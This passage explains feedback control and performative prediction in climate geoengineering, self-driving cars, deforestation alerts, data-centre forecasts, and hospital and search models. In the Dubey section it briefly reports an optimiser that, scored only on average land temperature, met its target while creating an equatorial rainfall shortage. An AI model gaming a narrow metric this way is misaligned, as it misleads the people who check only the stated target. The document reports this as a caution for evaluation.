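The atmospheric scientist Ron Prinn reportedly asked, "How can you engineer a system whose behaviour you don't understand?" MacMartin and colleagues answer that engineers do this routinely, in aircraft and heart pacemakers, by measuring the result and correcting for it. If a planner's estimate of how strongly aerosols cool the Earth is off by a factor of two, a fixed schedule of injections delivers half or double the intended cooling. A well-tuned feedback controller using the same estimate still reaches the target, but earlier or later than planned.

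Researchers designed a feedback controller on one climate model and tested it blind on another. The controller reached the target temperature on the second model, while a schedule worked out in advance on the first model missed it. The controller could tolerate errors of 50% in the climate's assumed sensitivity to sunlight. Using a second model is a much better test than using the same model twice, but the two models may share mistakes about the real climate.

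*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) extends the argument to climate policy as a whole. Economists typically use a model of the economy and climate to calculate the best path for decades ahead, an open-loop approach. Three well-known models given the same middle-of-the-road scenario produced coal use ranging from 235 to 510 exajoules. Cavraro proposes that planners carry out only the first step, measure the result, and then recalculate the rest.

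Feedback can make up for not knowing the size of a response, but only if the controller has the direction right. Reflecting more sunlight certainly cools the planet on average, but MacMartin and Kravitz warn that even the direction of its effect on rainfall in a particular region is uncertain. A controller that had the direction wrong would respond to a drought by increasing whatever was causing it, making the drought worse.

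### Why control enlarges some natural swings

Global temperature also rises and falls naturally, for example during El Niño, when the tropical Pacific warms for a year or so. The controller responds to these swings as it does to greenhouse warming, because both appear as the same gap. MacMartin and colleagues describe the consequences with a function $S(\omega)$, which compares the size of natural swings with and without control. Here $\omega$ is the frequency of the swing. When $S$ is below 1, control shrinks the swing, and when it is above 1, control enlarges it. For real systems like this one, a theorem from control engineering states that

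$$\int_0^\infty \log|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0 .$$

A reduction at some frequencies therefore requires an increase at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

The climate takes time to respond to a change in sunlight. A correction for a very slow temperature swing takes effect while it is still useful, but a correction for a faster one can take effect after the swing has reversed, pushing the temperature further in the direction it is already going. MacMartin and colleagues compare this to someone impatiently turning the taps of an unfamiliar shower.

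Slow decisions make the problem worse, just as old measurements did in the worked example at the start. If a committee meets every two years and looks at the average temperature since its last meeting, its information is on average a year old. Its decisions then stay in force for two years, which adds another year on average and brings the total delay to two years. The table gives the shortest possible response time (the time to close 63% of a gap) for two limits on how much control may enlarge natural swings.

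| Largest increase in any natural swing | Decisions every year | Decisions every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 years | 11 years |
| 20% | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |

MacMartin and colleagues checked these results in a full climate model, with control starting in 2040 and the 2020 temperature as the target. Every version reached the target, but with high gains and a decision every two years, the temperature then oscillated around it. The oscillation was stronger over land than over the sea, and nobody knows how such swings would affect people or ecosystems.

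Averaging several years of data before acting, so as not to react to a single warm year, only adds delay, because the sum in the controller's formula already averages the data. The best technical choice is to make small adjustments often, but governments would probably need a long time to agree on each one if the rest of the world was to accept it.

### How much a warm year changes the injection

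Connolly, Prewett and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control Algorithm*, measured how natural swings in climate affect the amount a controller injects. They took the controller from simulations that aim to hold warming near 1.5 °C and gave it temperature maps instead of connecting it to a running climate model. Each map combined the greenhouse warming expected for a given year with natural patterns such as El Niño.

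For the average climate of 2035, the year in which injection starts, the controller set the injection rate at 0.43 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Adding a moderate El Niño and a particular pressure pattern over the North Atlantic raised this by 65.1%, to 0.71 million tonnes. Adding the same patterns to the warmer climate of 2045 raised the rate by 8.3%, from 1.44 to 1.56 million tonnes. The percentage is smaller in 2045 mainly because greenhouse warming is greater, so natural variation makes up a smaller share of the total. The added tonnage is also smaller, at 0.12 million compared with 0.28 million. By 2045 the northern hemisphere is too warm compared with the south, which changes how the controller responds to some natural patterns.

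A repeat of the Pinatubo eruption would stop injection altogether in 2035 and cut it by about 40% in 2045. That seems sensible, since the eruption would also cool the planet. The response to El Niño is harder to defend. An El Niño usually fades within about a year, while the aerosols last for a year or more, so much of the extra cooling would arrive after the warm spell had ended. Connolly and colleagues ask whether a controller should respond only to long-term warming, but that would require separating the warming from natural variation in real time, which scientists cannot yet do reliably.

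These percentages probably overstate what a working controller would do in its first year, because Connolly and colleagues shortened the controller's normal five-year start-up period to one year and removed its memory of earlier gaps. Their method is good for finding which patterns the controller is sensitive to, but it can't show how the climate would react to the changed injections.

### AI that designs the intervention

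The controllers described so far adjust a few numbers. A newer approach uses differentiable climate models to search for the best pattern of cooling. A single calculation with such a model gives the effect of a small change in each input, so adding more inputs takes little extra computation.

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, used a model of the atmosphere called JAX-GCM. They warmed the whole ocean surface by 4 °C and let a program cool it again in five bands of latitude, choosing how much to cool each band. Its goal was to return the air over land to its original temperature. Let $d$ be the difference from the original temperature at each place, and let angle brackets stand for the average over land. The program minimised

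$$\langle d\rangle^2 + \beta\,\bigl\langle (d-\langle d\rangle)^2\bigr\rangle$$

plus small penalties for strong cooling and sudden changes. The first term measures the error in the average land temperature, and the second measures how unevenly the error is spread.

The program couldn't plan far ahead because weather is chaotic and tiny differences grow exponentially. Dubey and colleagues compared the calculated effects of changing each band with the effects they found by changing it and rerunning the model. The correlation was 0.91 over 7 days and 0.87 over 14, but only 0.49 over 28, when the calculated direction was typically wrong by more than 40 degrees. They therefore had the program plan eight days at a time, apply the plan, and then plan again from the new state of the simulated climate. Within ten weeks the land was close to its original temperature. Over two-year runs, the program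 removed 92.3% of the warming over land, and a three-year run maintained this result.

This percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because cooling every band by 4 °C also restored the average land temperature. But the program's pattern of cooling left smaller errors in local temperatures than even cooling of the same total strength. It also left smaller errors in rainfall, which the program was not instructed to restore. It reduced the squared error in rainfall by a factor of 9.8, compared with 6.9 for even cooling.

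The result was much worse when the researchers set $\beta$ to zero, so that only the average mattered. If one region is 3 °C too warm and another of the same size is 3 °C too cold, the average error is zero. The program now put about a third of its cooling at the equator, beneath the belt of heavy tropical rain. The average land temperature recovered just as well, but the equator went from too much rain to a shortage of similar size. Correcting this by including the pattern required only about 10% more cooling. A developer who checked only the target would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to test such programs on other quantities too.

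Dubey and colleagues also tested the cooling plan from JAX-GCM, without adjusting it, in two other models: LUCIE, which learned from weather data, and NeuralGCM, which combines physics with learned parts. In both, the plan restored the patterns of temperature and rainfall better than uniform cooling did. The test covered only one year because NeuralGCM becomes unstable after that. Although the plan worked in LUCIE, the program designed a noticeably different one when it started from scratch in that model, with the strongest cooling in the subtropics rather than at 45 degrees north.

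A fixed version of the plan, with each band held at its average cooling, did as well as the version that changed every eight days. In this experiment, the benefit came from finding a good pattern rather than from adjusting it. Adjustment could be more useful in the real climate because of unexpected events, such as eruptions, and errors in the model.

This work is a long way from deployment. No technology can set the temperature of the ocean surface directly. Real aerosols would have to cool it over years by blocking sunlight, while winds spread them. The model does not include aerosols, an ocean that responds, or limits on what aircraft can deliver. As Dubey and colleagues say, their work demonstrates an algorithm in an idealised problem.

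### Could anyone tell whether it was working?

Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) all work at Stardust Labs, an Israeli company developing an aerosol injection system. Their paper, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, is therefore a developer's account of how others should judge its product. They suggest that such a system could be ready within a decade. They also acknowledge that natural anomalies in a region's climate could exceed the effect of the aerosols for years to decades, so a system working as designed might appear to have failed.

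Natural variation could also hide real damage. If a country suffered a severe drought two years after injection began, neither the country nor the operators could easily prove whether the aerosols had caused it.

A cautious trial wouldn't settle the matter. Waxman and colleagues propose an intermediate stage that reflects about 0.1% of sunlight, roughly 0.3 watts per square metre. In MacMartin and colleagues' simple climate model, this would cool the Earth by only about 0.13 °C after ten years, about as much as a strong El Niño warms it for a year.

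Stardust proposes controlling the aerosols rather than the climate. Satellites and aircraft can measure how much sunlight the particles reflect far sooner than anyone can detect a change in rainfall. The proposal requires monthly adjustments, predictions of reflected sunlight accurate to 10%, and control of the balance between the hemispheres to within 0.2 watts per square metre. MacMartin and Kravitz had suggested a similar design, in which a fast loop maintains the planned aerosol layer and a slower loop revises the plan based on the climate's response.

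The fast loop would remove much of the delay and correct mistakes about how the particles behave, but it can't show whether the plan itself is good. An operator could produce exactly the intended layer of aerosols and still disrupt a monsoon. Waxman and colleagues accept that small experiments cannot determine the effects on climate, and they leave the choice of plan to a wider scientific effort.

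Some of the limits would also be hard to enforce. The proposal allows a loss of at most 1 Dobson unit of ozone, averaged over most of the globe, compared with a loss of about 10 units in the early 1990s. This limit is slightly below the smallest trend that instruments can currently detect over a decade, so a system could exceed it for years before anyone was sure.

### Termination shock

Aerosols fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If aerosol injection offset a lot of warming and then stopped suddenly, that warming would occur quickly, an effect climate scientists call termination shock.

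MacMartin and colleagues' simple model shows roughly how fast the Earth would warm if aerosol injection ended. Suppose aerosols are holding back 2.4 watts per square metre, which would eventually warm the Earth by 2 °C. The table gives the extra warming, compared with continued injection, for an abrupt stop and for an even reduction over ten years. After the abrupt stop, the remaining aerosol effect falls by 63% each year.

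| Years since the change began | Abrupt stop | Ten-year phase-down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 °C | 0.04 °C |
| 5 | 0.81 °C | 0.33 °C |
| 10 | 1.04 °C | 0.82 °C |
| 20 | 1.25 °C | 1.18 °C |

The Earth has recently warmed by roughly 0.25 °C per decade, so an abrupt stop would produce about a decade's warming in the first year. A phase-down would avoid that jump and give people, crops and wildlife more time to adapt, but after 20 years the temperature would be almost the same as after an abrupt stop. Only removing carbon dioxide from the air during the phase-down would prevent the warming itself.

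Waxman and colleagues require a system to allow both a rapid stop and a gradual phase-down over years to a decade. They also want the particles to lose most of their effect within about a year once injection stops. This rapid loss makes it easier to abandon a system that turns out to be harmful, but also causes the shock if the system stops by accident.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that people have overestimated the danger. A few powerful countries acting together could keep spare aircraft and equipment and restart injection before much warming appeared. Only an extreme catastrophe would then stop it for long. Their argument is persuasive about accidents and sabotage but less reassuring about political disputes, since the countries would have to keep cooperating for as long as the greenhouse gases remained.

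If an automatic controller kept adding up the yearly temperature gaps while the aircraft were grounded, the sum would be very large by the time they flew again, and the controller would inject too much. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by freezing the sum when the equipment can't respond.

### Self-driving cars and extra travel

A self-driving car can save fuel by accelerating smoothly and choosing efficient routes. It also makes travel cheaper and lets passengers work or sleep on the way, so people may travel more. The rebound effect is the part of a saving that is lost to extra use. If the extra use exceeds the saving, economists call it backfire.

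Let $s$ be the share of energy saved per mile and $r$ the increase in miles travelled. Total energy use is then multiplied by

$$(1-s)(1+r).$$

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), which argues for "planet-centered" AI, cites *Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* (Onat, Mandouri and colleagues, 2023) for an average saving of 21% in operating emissions. If emissions are proportional to energy use, a 27% increase in travel would cancel that saving.

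Estimates of the extra travel fall on both sides of that figure. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019) used data from a 2017 American travel survey to estimate how people respond to changes in fuel costs and the value of their time. According to Pérez-Ortiz, it predicts that travel will increase by 2 to 47%. Combined with the 21% saving, the low end would cut emissions by 19% and the high end would raise them by 16%. The study finds backfire most likely among people with higher incomes, because it values travel time by wages and these people therefore gain most from being able to do something else in the car.

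Forecasts like this rely on how people behave in ordinary cars. An experiment in the Sacramento region simulated self-driving cars more directly by giving 43 households a personal chauffeur for one or two weeks. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* reports that the households' cars travelled 60% more miles on average. More than half of the extra miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car.

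Even if emissions per mile fell by 21%, 60% more travel would raise total emissions by 26%. The experiment was small, and people given a chauffeur for a week may try things they wouldn't keep doing. But a week is also too short for anyone to move farther from work, which could increase travel for years. One remedy would be to charge for empty trips, which would discourage the miles that benefit people least.

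Extra travel can bring benefits as well as harm. Miles rose most in households that had difficulty getting around, and for someone who can't drive, those miles may be the main benefit of the technology. Letmathe and Paegert (2025), in *Automated vehicles and sustainability when considering rebound effects*, added up environmental, social and time costs for Germany and found that traffic could grow by 34 to 47% before conditions became worse than today, depending on the area and on whether people shared the cars. Shared cars in rural areas were best for the environment and society but took the most passenger time, so few people might choose them.

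Congestion normally slows the growth of traffic because some drivers stay at home to avoid jams. People who can sleep through a jam in a self-driving car have less reason to stay at home, so congestion limits traffic less. A developer who measures only energy per mile would miss this effect, because energy per mile can keep falling while total energy use rises. Building the cars also uses energy. Pérez-Ortiz reports that Onat and colleagues, in a full accounting, estimate that self-driving electric cars cause about 8% more greenhouse gas emissions than ordinary electric cars.

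### Satellite alerts and forest clearing

In 2004 Brazil began using a satellite system called DETER to spot new clearings in the Amazon and send enforcement officers to them within weeks. The area cleared each year fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012. Prices for beef and soy also changed during those years, and the government created new reserves and restricted loans to landowners who broke the law, so the fall alone doesn't show that the alerts worked.

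In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023), Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha used cloud cover to separate the effect of monitoring and enforcement from other influences on forest clearing. The satellites could not see through cloud, so officers issued fewer fines in places that happened to be cloudy. The researchers compared clearing in the following year, after allowing for the effect of rain and temperature on farming. This comparison provides strong evidence because landowners don't control cloud cover. The researchers estimated that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half reduces clearing by about 25%.

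Landowners control how they clear forest. Brazil's original satellite monitoring system could detect only clearings larger than about 25 hectares, and smaller ones made up a growing share of the total after enforcement began. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards et al., 2017) compared the official figures with other satellite data and found signs that landowners had shifted to clearing in ways and places that the official system missed, including forest that its maps did not count. Some of the recorded decline therefore probably reflected a shift to clearing that the system could not measure. Brazil later introduced a higher-resolution version that detects clearings of about three hectares.

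Analysts interpret DETER's images by eye, while newer services rely on machine learning. One of them, GLAD, scans satellite images of the tropics and publishes alerts that anyone can subscribe to. In *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (2021), Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied 22 countries and found that subscriptions lowered the probability of forest loss by 18% in Africa, but had no detectable effect in South America or Asia.

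Alerts can also help people who live in the forest. Tara Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen ran a randomised trial with 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, some of which received monthly alerts, training and payment for patrols. Forest loss in the communities that received this support was 52% lower in the first year and 21% lower in the second. The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of paying people to patrol.

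Satellites cover the whole forest, so a region without patrols still produces data, unlike in the police patrol model of Ensign and colleagues. But the feedback loop only works if somebody acts on the alerts. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, when the government had weakened enforcement, even though the satellites were better than ever. It fell again after a new government restored enforcement in 2023.

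### Data centres and the forecasts of their demand

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is a little under 2% of the world's electricity consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA) now expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

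Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. A 1999 *Forbes* article predicted that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade, which was far too high. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) showed that data centres' work grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use rose by only 6%, because more efficient equipment offset nearly all the growth. Since then, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres had tripled their electricity use in nine years, to 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028.

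A range that wide makes planning difficult for electricity companies, because they must decide years in advance what to build. Their decisions can also make a forecast come true. If a company expects high demand and builds power stations, the spare capacity attracts data centres. If it expects low demand and builds nothing, developers can't get a connection and go elsewhere. As with the bank run, more than one forecast could prove correct, but here the forecast the company acts on affects emissions. In 2025, for example, Georgia Power won approval to keep coal units open for longer, largely because it expected demand from data centres.

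Forecasts of electricity demand can also be too high. Developers often ask several electricity companies to connect the same project, so adding up the requests counts it more than once. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. If power stations are built for projects that don't, households and other customers might have to help pay for them.

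AI can also reduce energy use. Since 2018, Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and applies the best ones within limits set by the operators. Google reported savings of around 30% of cooling energy. This closed loop clearly works, and the building's owner can measure the result within minutes. But cheaper computing may increase demand for it, so the savings in each building don't measure the effect on total energy consumption.

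In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the world's energy-related total. That would be several times the emissions from data centres' electricity use, which it estimated at 300 to 500 million tonnes a year by then. The IEA saw no sign that adoption on this scale was under way, and it warned that rebound effects could cancel part of the benefit, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport.

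## Why these systems are hard to evaluate

If an electricity company builds power stations because it expects high demand, and data centres then arrive, nobody can observe how many would have come without the new capacity. Evaluating a system that affects its own data requires an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the prediction or action. The usual test of a machine-learning model doesn't provide this estimate. Developers run the new model on stored records and compare its predictions with outcomes that occurred while an older model, or no model, was in use.

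Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the resulting error in a simple case. Suppose an outcome rises by $\alpha$ for every unit by which the prediction rises, and a developer fits a new model perfectly to data gathered under an old one. After release, the new model's mean squared error exceeds its test result by

$$\alpha^2 d^2,$$

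where $d^2$ is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 20 percentage points, the outcomes move by 10 points and the squared error rises by 0.01. The test score contains no trace of $\alpha$, because the stored records come from only one point on the distribution map.

### A warning that works

A hospital has 1,000 patients, and a model flags 100 of them as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 60 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 40 of the other 900. The model's precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients whom it flagged) are both 60%. Staff then start treating every flagged patient, which prevents 40 of the 60 cases.

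| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Precision | 60% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 33% |

The predictions are the same in both columns, and 40 more patients stay well in the second, yet both scores fall. A team that monitored only these scores might withdraw the model. A faulty model that flagged the wrong patients could also have a precision of 20%. The total number of deteriorating patients falls from 100 to 60, which is a better sign, but a milder winter could also cause this drop.

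Retraining on the new records would undo the benefit. In those records, 80 of the 100 patients with every warning sign stayed well, so the next model estimates the risk for such patients at only 20%. If the hospital flags patients above 30%, it stops flagging this group, the extra treatment ends, and 60 in 100 deteriorate, as before. The model trained on those cases then flags the group again. Recording who received treatment doesn't solve the problem if staff treat every flagged patient, because the records then contain no untreated patients with the same signs.

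### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can also remain accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that tries to reduce over-treatment of people with end-stage cancer by giving radiotherapy only to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help more, and their earlier deaths then match the model's predictions.

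Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones survived for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, so under the new rule 70 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast ones do. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, although 20 more patients have died.

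The meaning of a change in AUC depends on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now. The table gives the results van Amsterdam and colleagues derive for two kinds of patient at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| New rule | Previous practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those with the worst outlook | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
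| Treat those with the worst outlook | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those with the best outlook | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those with the best outlook | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The hospital with 100 flagged patients belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models held steady or improved even when the treatment had an ordinary, similar effect in both groups.

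Calibration is no better as a safety check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatment, because its predictions can stay correct only if treatment didn't change, or changed only for patients whose outcomes it doesn't affect. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration, but a harmful one loses it too, for example when patients with a predicted survival of 50% go on to have an actual survival of 30%. The researchers found that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI nevertheless concentrated on predictive performance.

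### Several models in one hospital

A hospital may use several models, each of which changes the records that the others learn from. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked.

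In the first scenario, clinicians began acting on a model that predicts death, and the hospital then retrained it. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, one round of retraining reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9 to 39%. In the second, the hospital introduced a model for acute kidney injury before building the one for death, whose specificity fell by 8 to 15%. In the third, the hospital introduced both models at the same time, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%.

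Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case and suggested that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. The size of the damage in a real hospital is uncertain because nobody usually knows beforehand how often clinicians will follow a model or how much doing so will help.

Retraining can still be the right response to changes the system did not cause. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using data from 2018 to 2023. Retraining every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The model's predictions had no effect on admissions in this simulation, so newer records were more relevant. Before deciding whether to retrain, a developer has to know if the system itself is causing the change.

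### Holdouts and whole-group experiments

The most direct way to estimate the counterfactual is a randomised holdout. The hospital hides the flags of some randomly chosen patients and cares for them as it would without the model. If it hides 50 of the 100 flags, about 30 of those patients will deteriorate, compared with about 10 of the 50 whom staff treat. The hidden half shows that the model's true precision is 60%, and the difference between the halves is the effect of acting on a flag. The hospital can also use data from the hidden half to train the next model to predict patients' risk without that treatment.

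But about 20 patients in the holdout will deteriorate who would have stayed well with treatment. Hiding only ten flags instead of 50 reduces this to about four, but raises the standard error of the precision estimate from 7 to about 15 percentage points.

A holdout also requires that one patient's flag not affect another patient's outcome. If nurses hurry to flagged patients and neglect the rest, the holdout patients do worse than they would in a hospital without the model, and the comparison overstates the benefit. If staff learn from the flags to recognise the warning signs themselves, they may treat holdout patients too, and the comparison would then understate the benefit.

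van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of the others. If the trial assigns whole hospitals, any neglect of unflagged patients counts against the model, as it should. The method assumes that the groups don't affect one another, so it fails if, for instance, doctors move between them and take new habits along.

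Patients in the same group also tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05 between patients in a group, 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent patients. A social platform would have the same problem if it randomized groups of users to measure effects on friends and creators, which experiments on scattered users miss. Comparing outcomes before and after a release is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

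### Learning from past predictions

Developers who can't run an experiment may still be able to estimate a prediction's effect from records, provided the records include the predictions themselves, which most datasets leave out. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang propose training a second model to predict each person's outcome from both their features and the prediction made about them. That model could then estimate what would happen under different predictions.

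The first model calculated its predictions from the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is $2x + 0.5p$, where $x$ is a feature and $p$ the prediction. If the first model always predicts $p=x$, every outcome equals $2.5x$. The records would be identical if the outcome were simply $2.5x$ and predictions had no effect.

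Random variation in the predictions solves this, because people with the same features then receive different predictions. In simulations, even a little noise was enough. Some organisations already add noise to protect privacy, but a lender can't normally assign interest rates at random to see who defaults.

A nonlinear first model can also help. If it predicts $p = x + x^2$, the outcome becomes $2.5x + 0.5x^2$. An analyst who assumes that the feature's own effect is linear can attribute the squared term to the prediction and recover its coefficient of 0.5. The estimate depends on that assumption, which can't be checked from the records.

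The third possibility uses yes-or-no predictions. A hospital that flags patients above a risk of 30% can compare those at 29% with those at 31%. The two groups are nearly identical, so a sudden drop in deterioration at the threshold is probably due to the flag. This assumes that nothing else changes at 30%, and the result may not apply to patients far from the threshold.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested the approach on American census data with simulated reactions. When one of these conditions held, the second model predicted outcomes under new predictions about as well as a model trained directly on the new data. When none held, the second model made larger errors with the predictions included than without them. The method also assumes that predictions change outcomes but not people's features, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. The researchers advise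 making small changes to a model, because estimates become less reliable as the new predictions move further from the old ones.

### Detecting drift caused by the model

Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when data changes, whatever the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, a method designed to detect only the changes that predictions cause. It temporarily replaces a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. The method divides a feature's range into bands, predicts "yes" for every case in one band and "no" in the next, and swaps the two after a fixed number of cases. If predictions influence which cases arrive, the number of cases in a band should rise or fall depending on the band's current label. A change from outside, such as a holiday, should not follow the swaps.

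Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this mainly on artificial streams of 100,000 cases. Detection improved when they left more time between swaps, so that reactions could build up. It became less reliable when they sent more cases to an ordinary model and fewer to the pattern. When predictions had no influence, the method raised false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs. The upper end is high for a statistical test set at the 1% level, though the researchers call the result promising.

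The method assumes that reactions appear before the next swap, so it could miss the reactions of borrowers who take years to adapt. It also needs arbitrary predictions, which might be acceptable in an advertising system but would be dangerous on a hospital ward.

### Measuring a search engine's influence

Performative power is a measure of how much the operator of a system could change people's behaviour. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

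$$P = \max_{a}\ \frac{\mathrm{E}\,\delta(x_1, x_1^{a}) + \dots + \mathrm{E}\,\delta(x_N, x_N^{a})}{N}.$$

Here $x_1$ is the first person's current data, such as their clicks, $x_1^{a}$ is what that data would be if the operator took action $a$, and $\mathrm{E}\,\delta$ is the expected distance between the two. $P$ is the largest average distance, over all $N$ people, that any available action could produce. A researcher who measures the effect of one action therefore has a lower bound on $P$, since another action might have a larger effect.

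If performative power is low, an operator can gain little by steering. In Hardt and colleagues' market model, a monopoly can have a lot of performative power, but competition between just two firms can reduce it to zero if people regard their services as interchangeable.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a lower bound on how much a search engine can influence what users click. They studied the kind of change Google made when its search algorithm demoted rival shopping-comparison services and displayed its own in a prominent box, for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. The researchers had no access to the algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that randomly chose an arrangement of the results for each search before participants saw them. Over five months, 85 people supplied 45,625 usable clicks,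 almost all of them on Google.

Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the combined effect of a one-place demotion, the box and advertisements was a 66% loss of clicks, but these pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Click data would therefore seem to confirm any of these rankings, which makes it a poor test of which is best. Google's order had some merit, because its preferred result attracted more clicks in first place than the alternatives did when they were put there.

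The participants may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them personally. But the European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't change how people behave in the next, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the measured effect is a lower bound only if users don't affect one another. To avoid lasting effects, the researchers kept the changes too small for test users to notice. They therefore measured the immediate influence on clicks, not how users or website owners would adapt to a permanent change.

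### When a trial misleads

Companies often release a model to a small group first, but that group may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on such a group can work for the wider population. One example is a navigation app with a new model that is tested in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the trial do what the app predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The predictions then match the trial data, and retraining fits the model even more closely to the trial drivers, but the model fails after the full release.

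They prove limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on its sample. For a model that has affected only the sample, the limit has the form

$$\text{gap} \le S(n) + C_T\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample, $m$ is the largest number of people in it who react in any round, and $p$ is at least 1. The term $S(n)$ is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second term shrinks only if a smaller share of people react. The factor $C_T$ can grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds $T$ if the reactions are strong enough. When the wider population reacts too, the limits grow in a similar way.

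Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. If those changes were reactions to a model's predictions, the model's error on new people could exceed its error on the sample by up to 0.30, with 95% confidence. The changes for these 1,816 people account for all but 0.01 of that 0.30. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of finding work would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

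In a second, partly simulated example, a job centre assigned training to the people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed. The guarantee on its predictions weakened as it helped more people. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The hospital faces the same trade-off, since treating all 100 flagged patients does the most good but leaves no evidence of what would have happened to them without treatment.

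These limits are worst cases rather than measured errors, so a model that helps many people may still predict well. The German records also contain no past predictions, so the example is only an illustration, not a test. The advice is to keep the model that was fitted before anyone reacted and use the later data to estimate how many people will react to it. This gives better guarantees than repeatedly retraining the model on the changed sample.

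### One world and no comparison group

When people affect one another, changing one person's prediction has a different effect from giving everyone a new model. If the affected group is a whole market or the whole planet, there is no separate group to compare it with.

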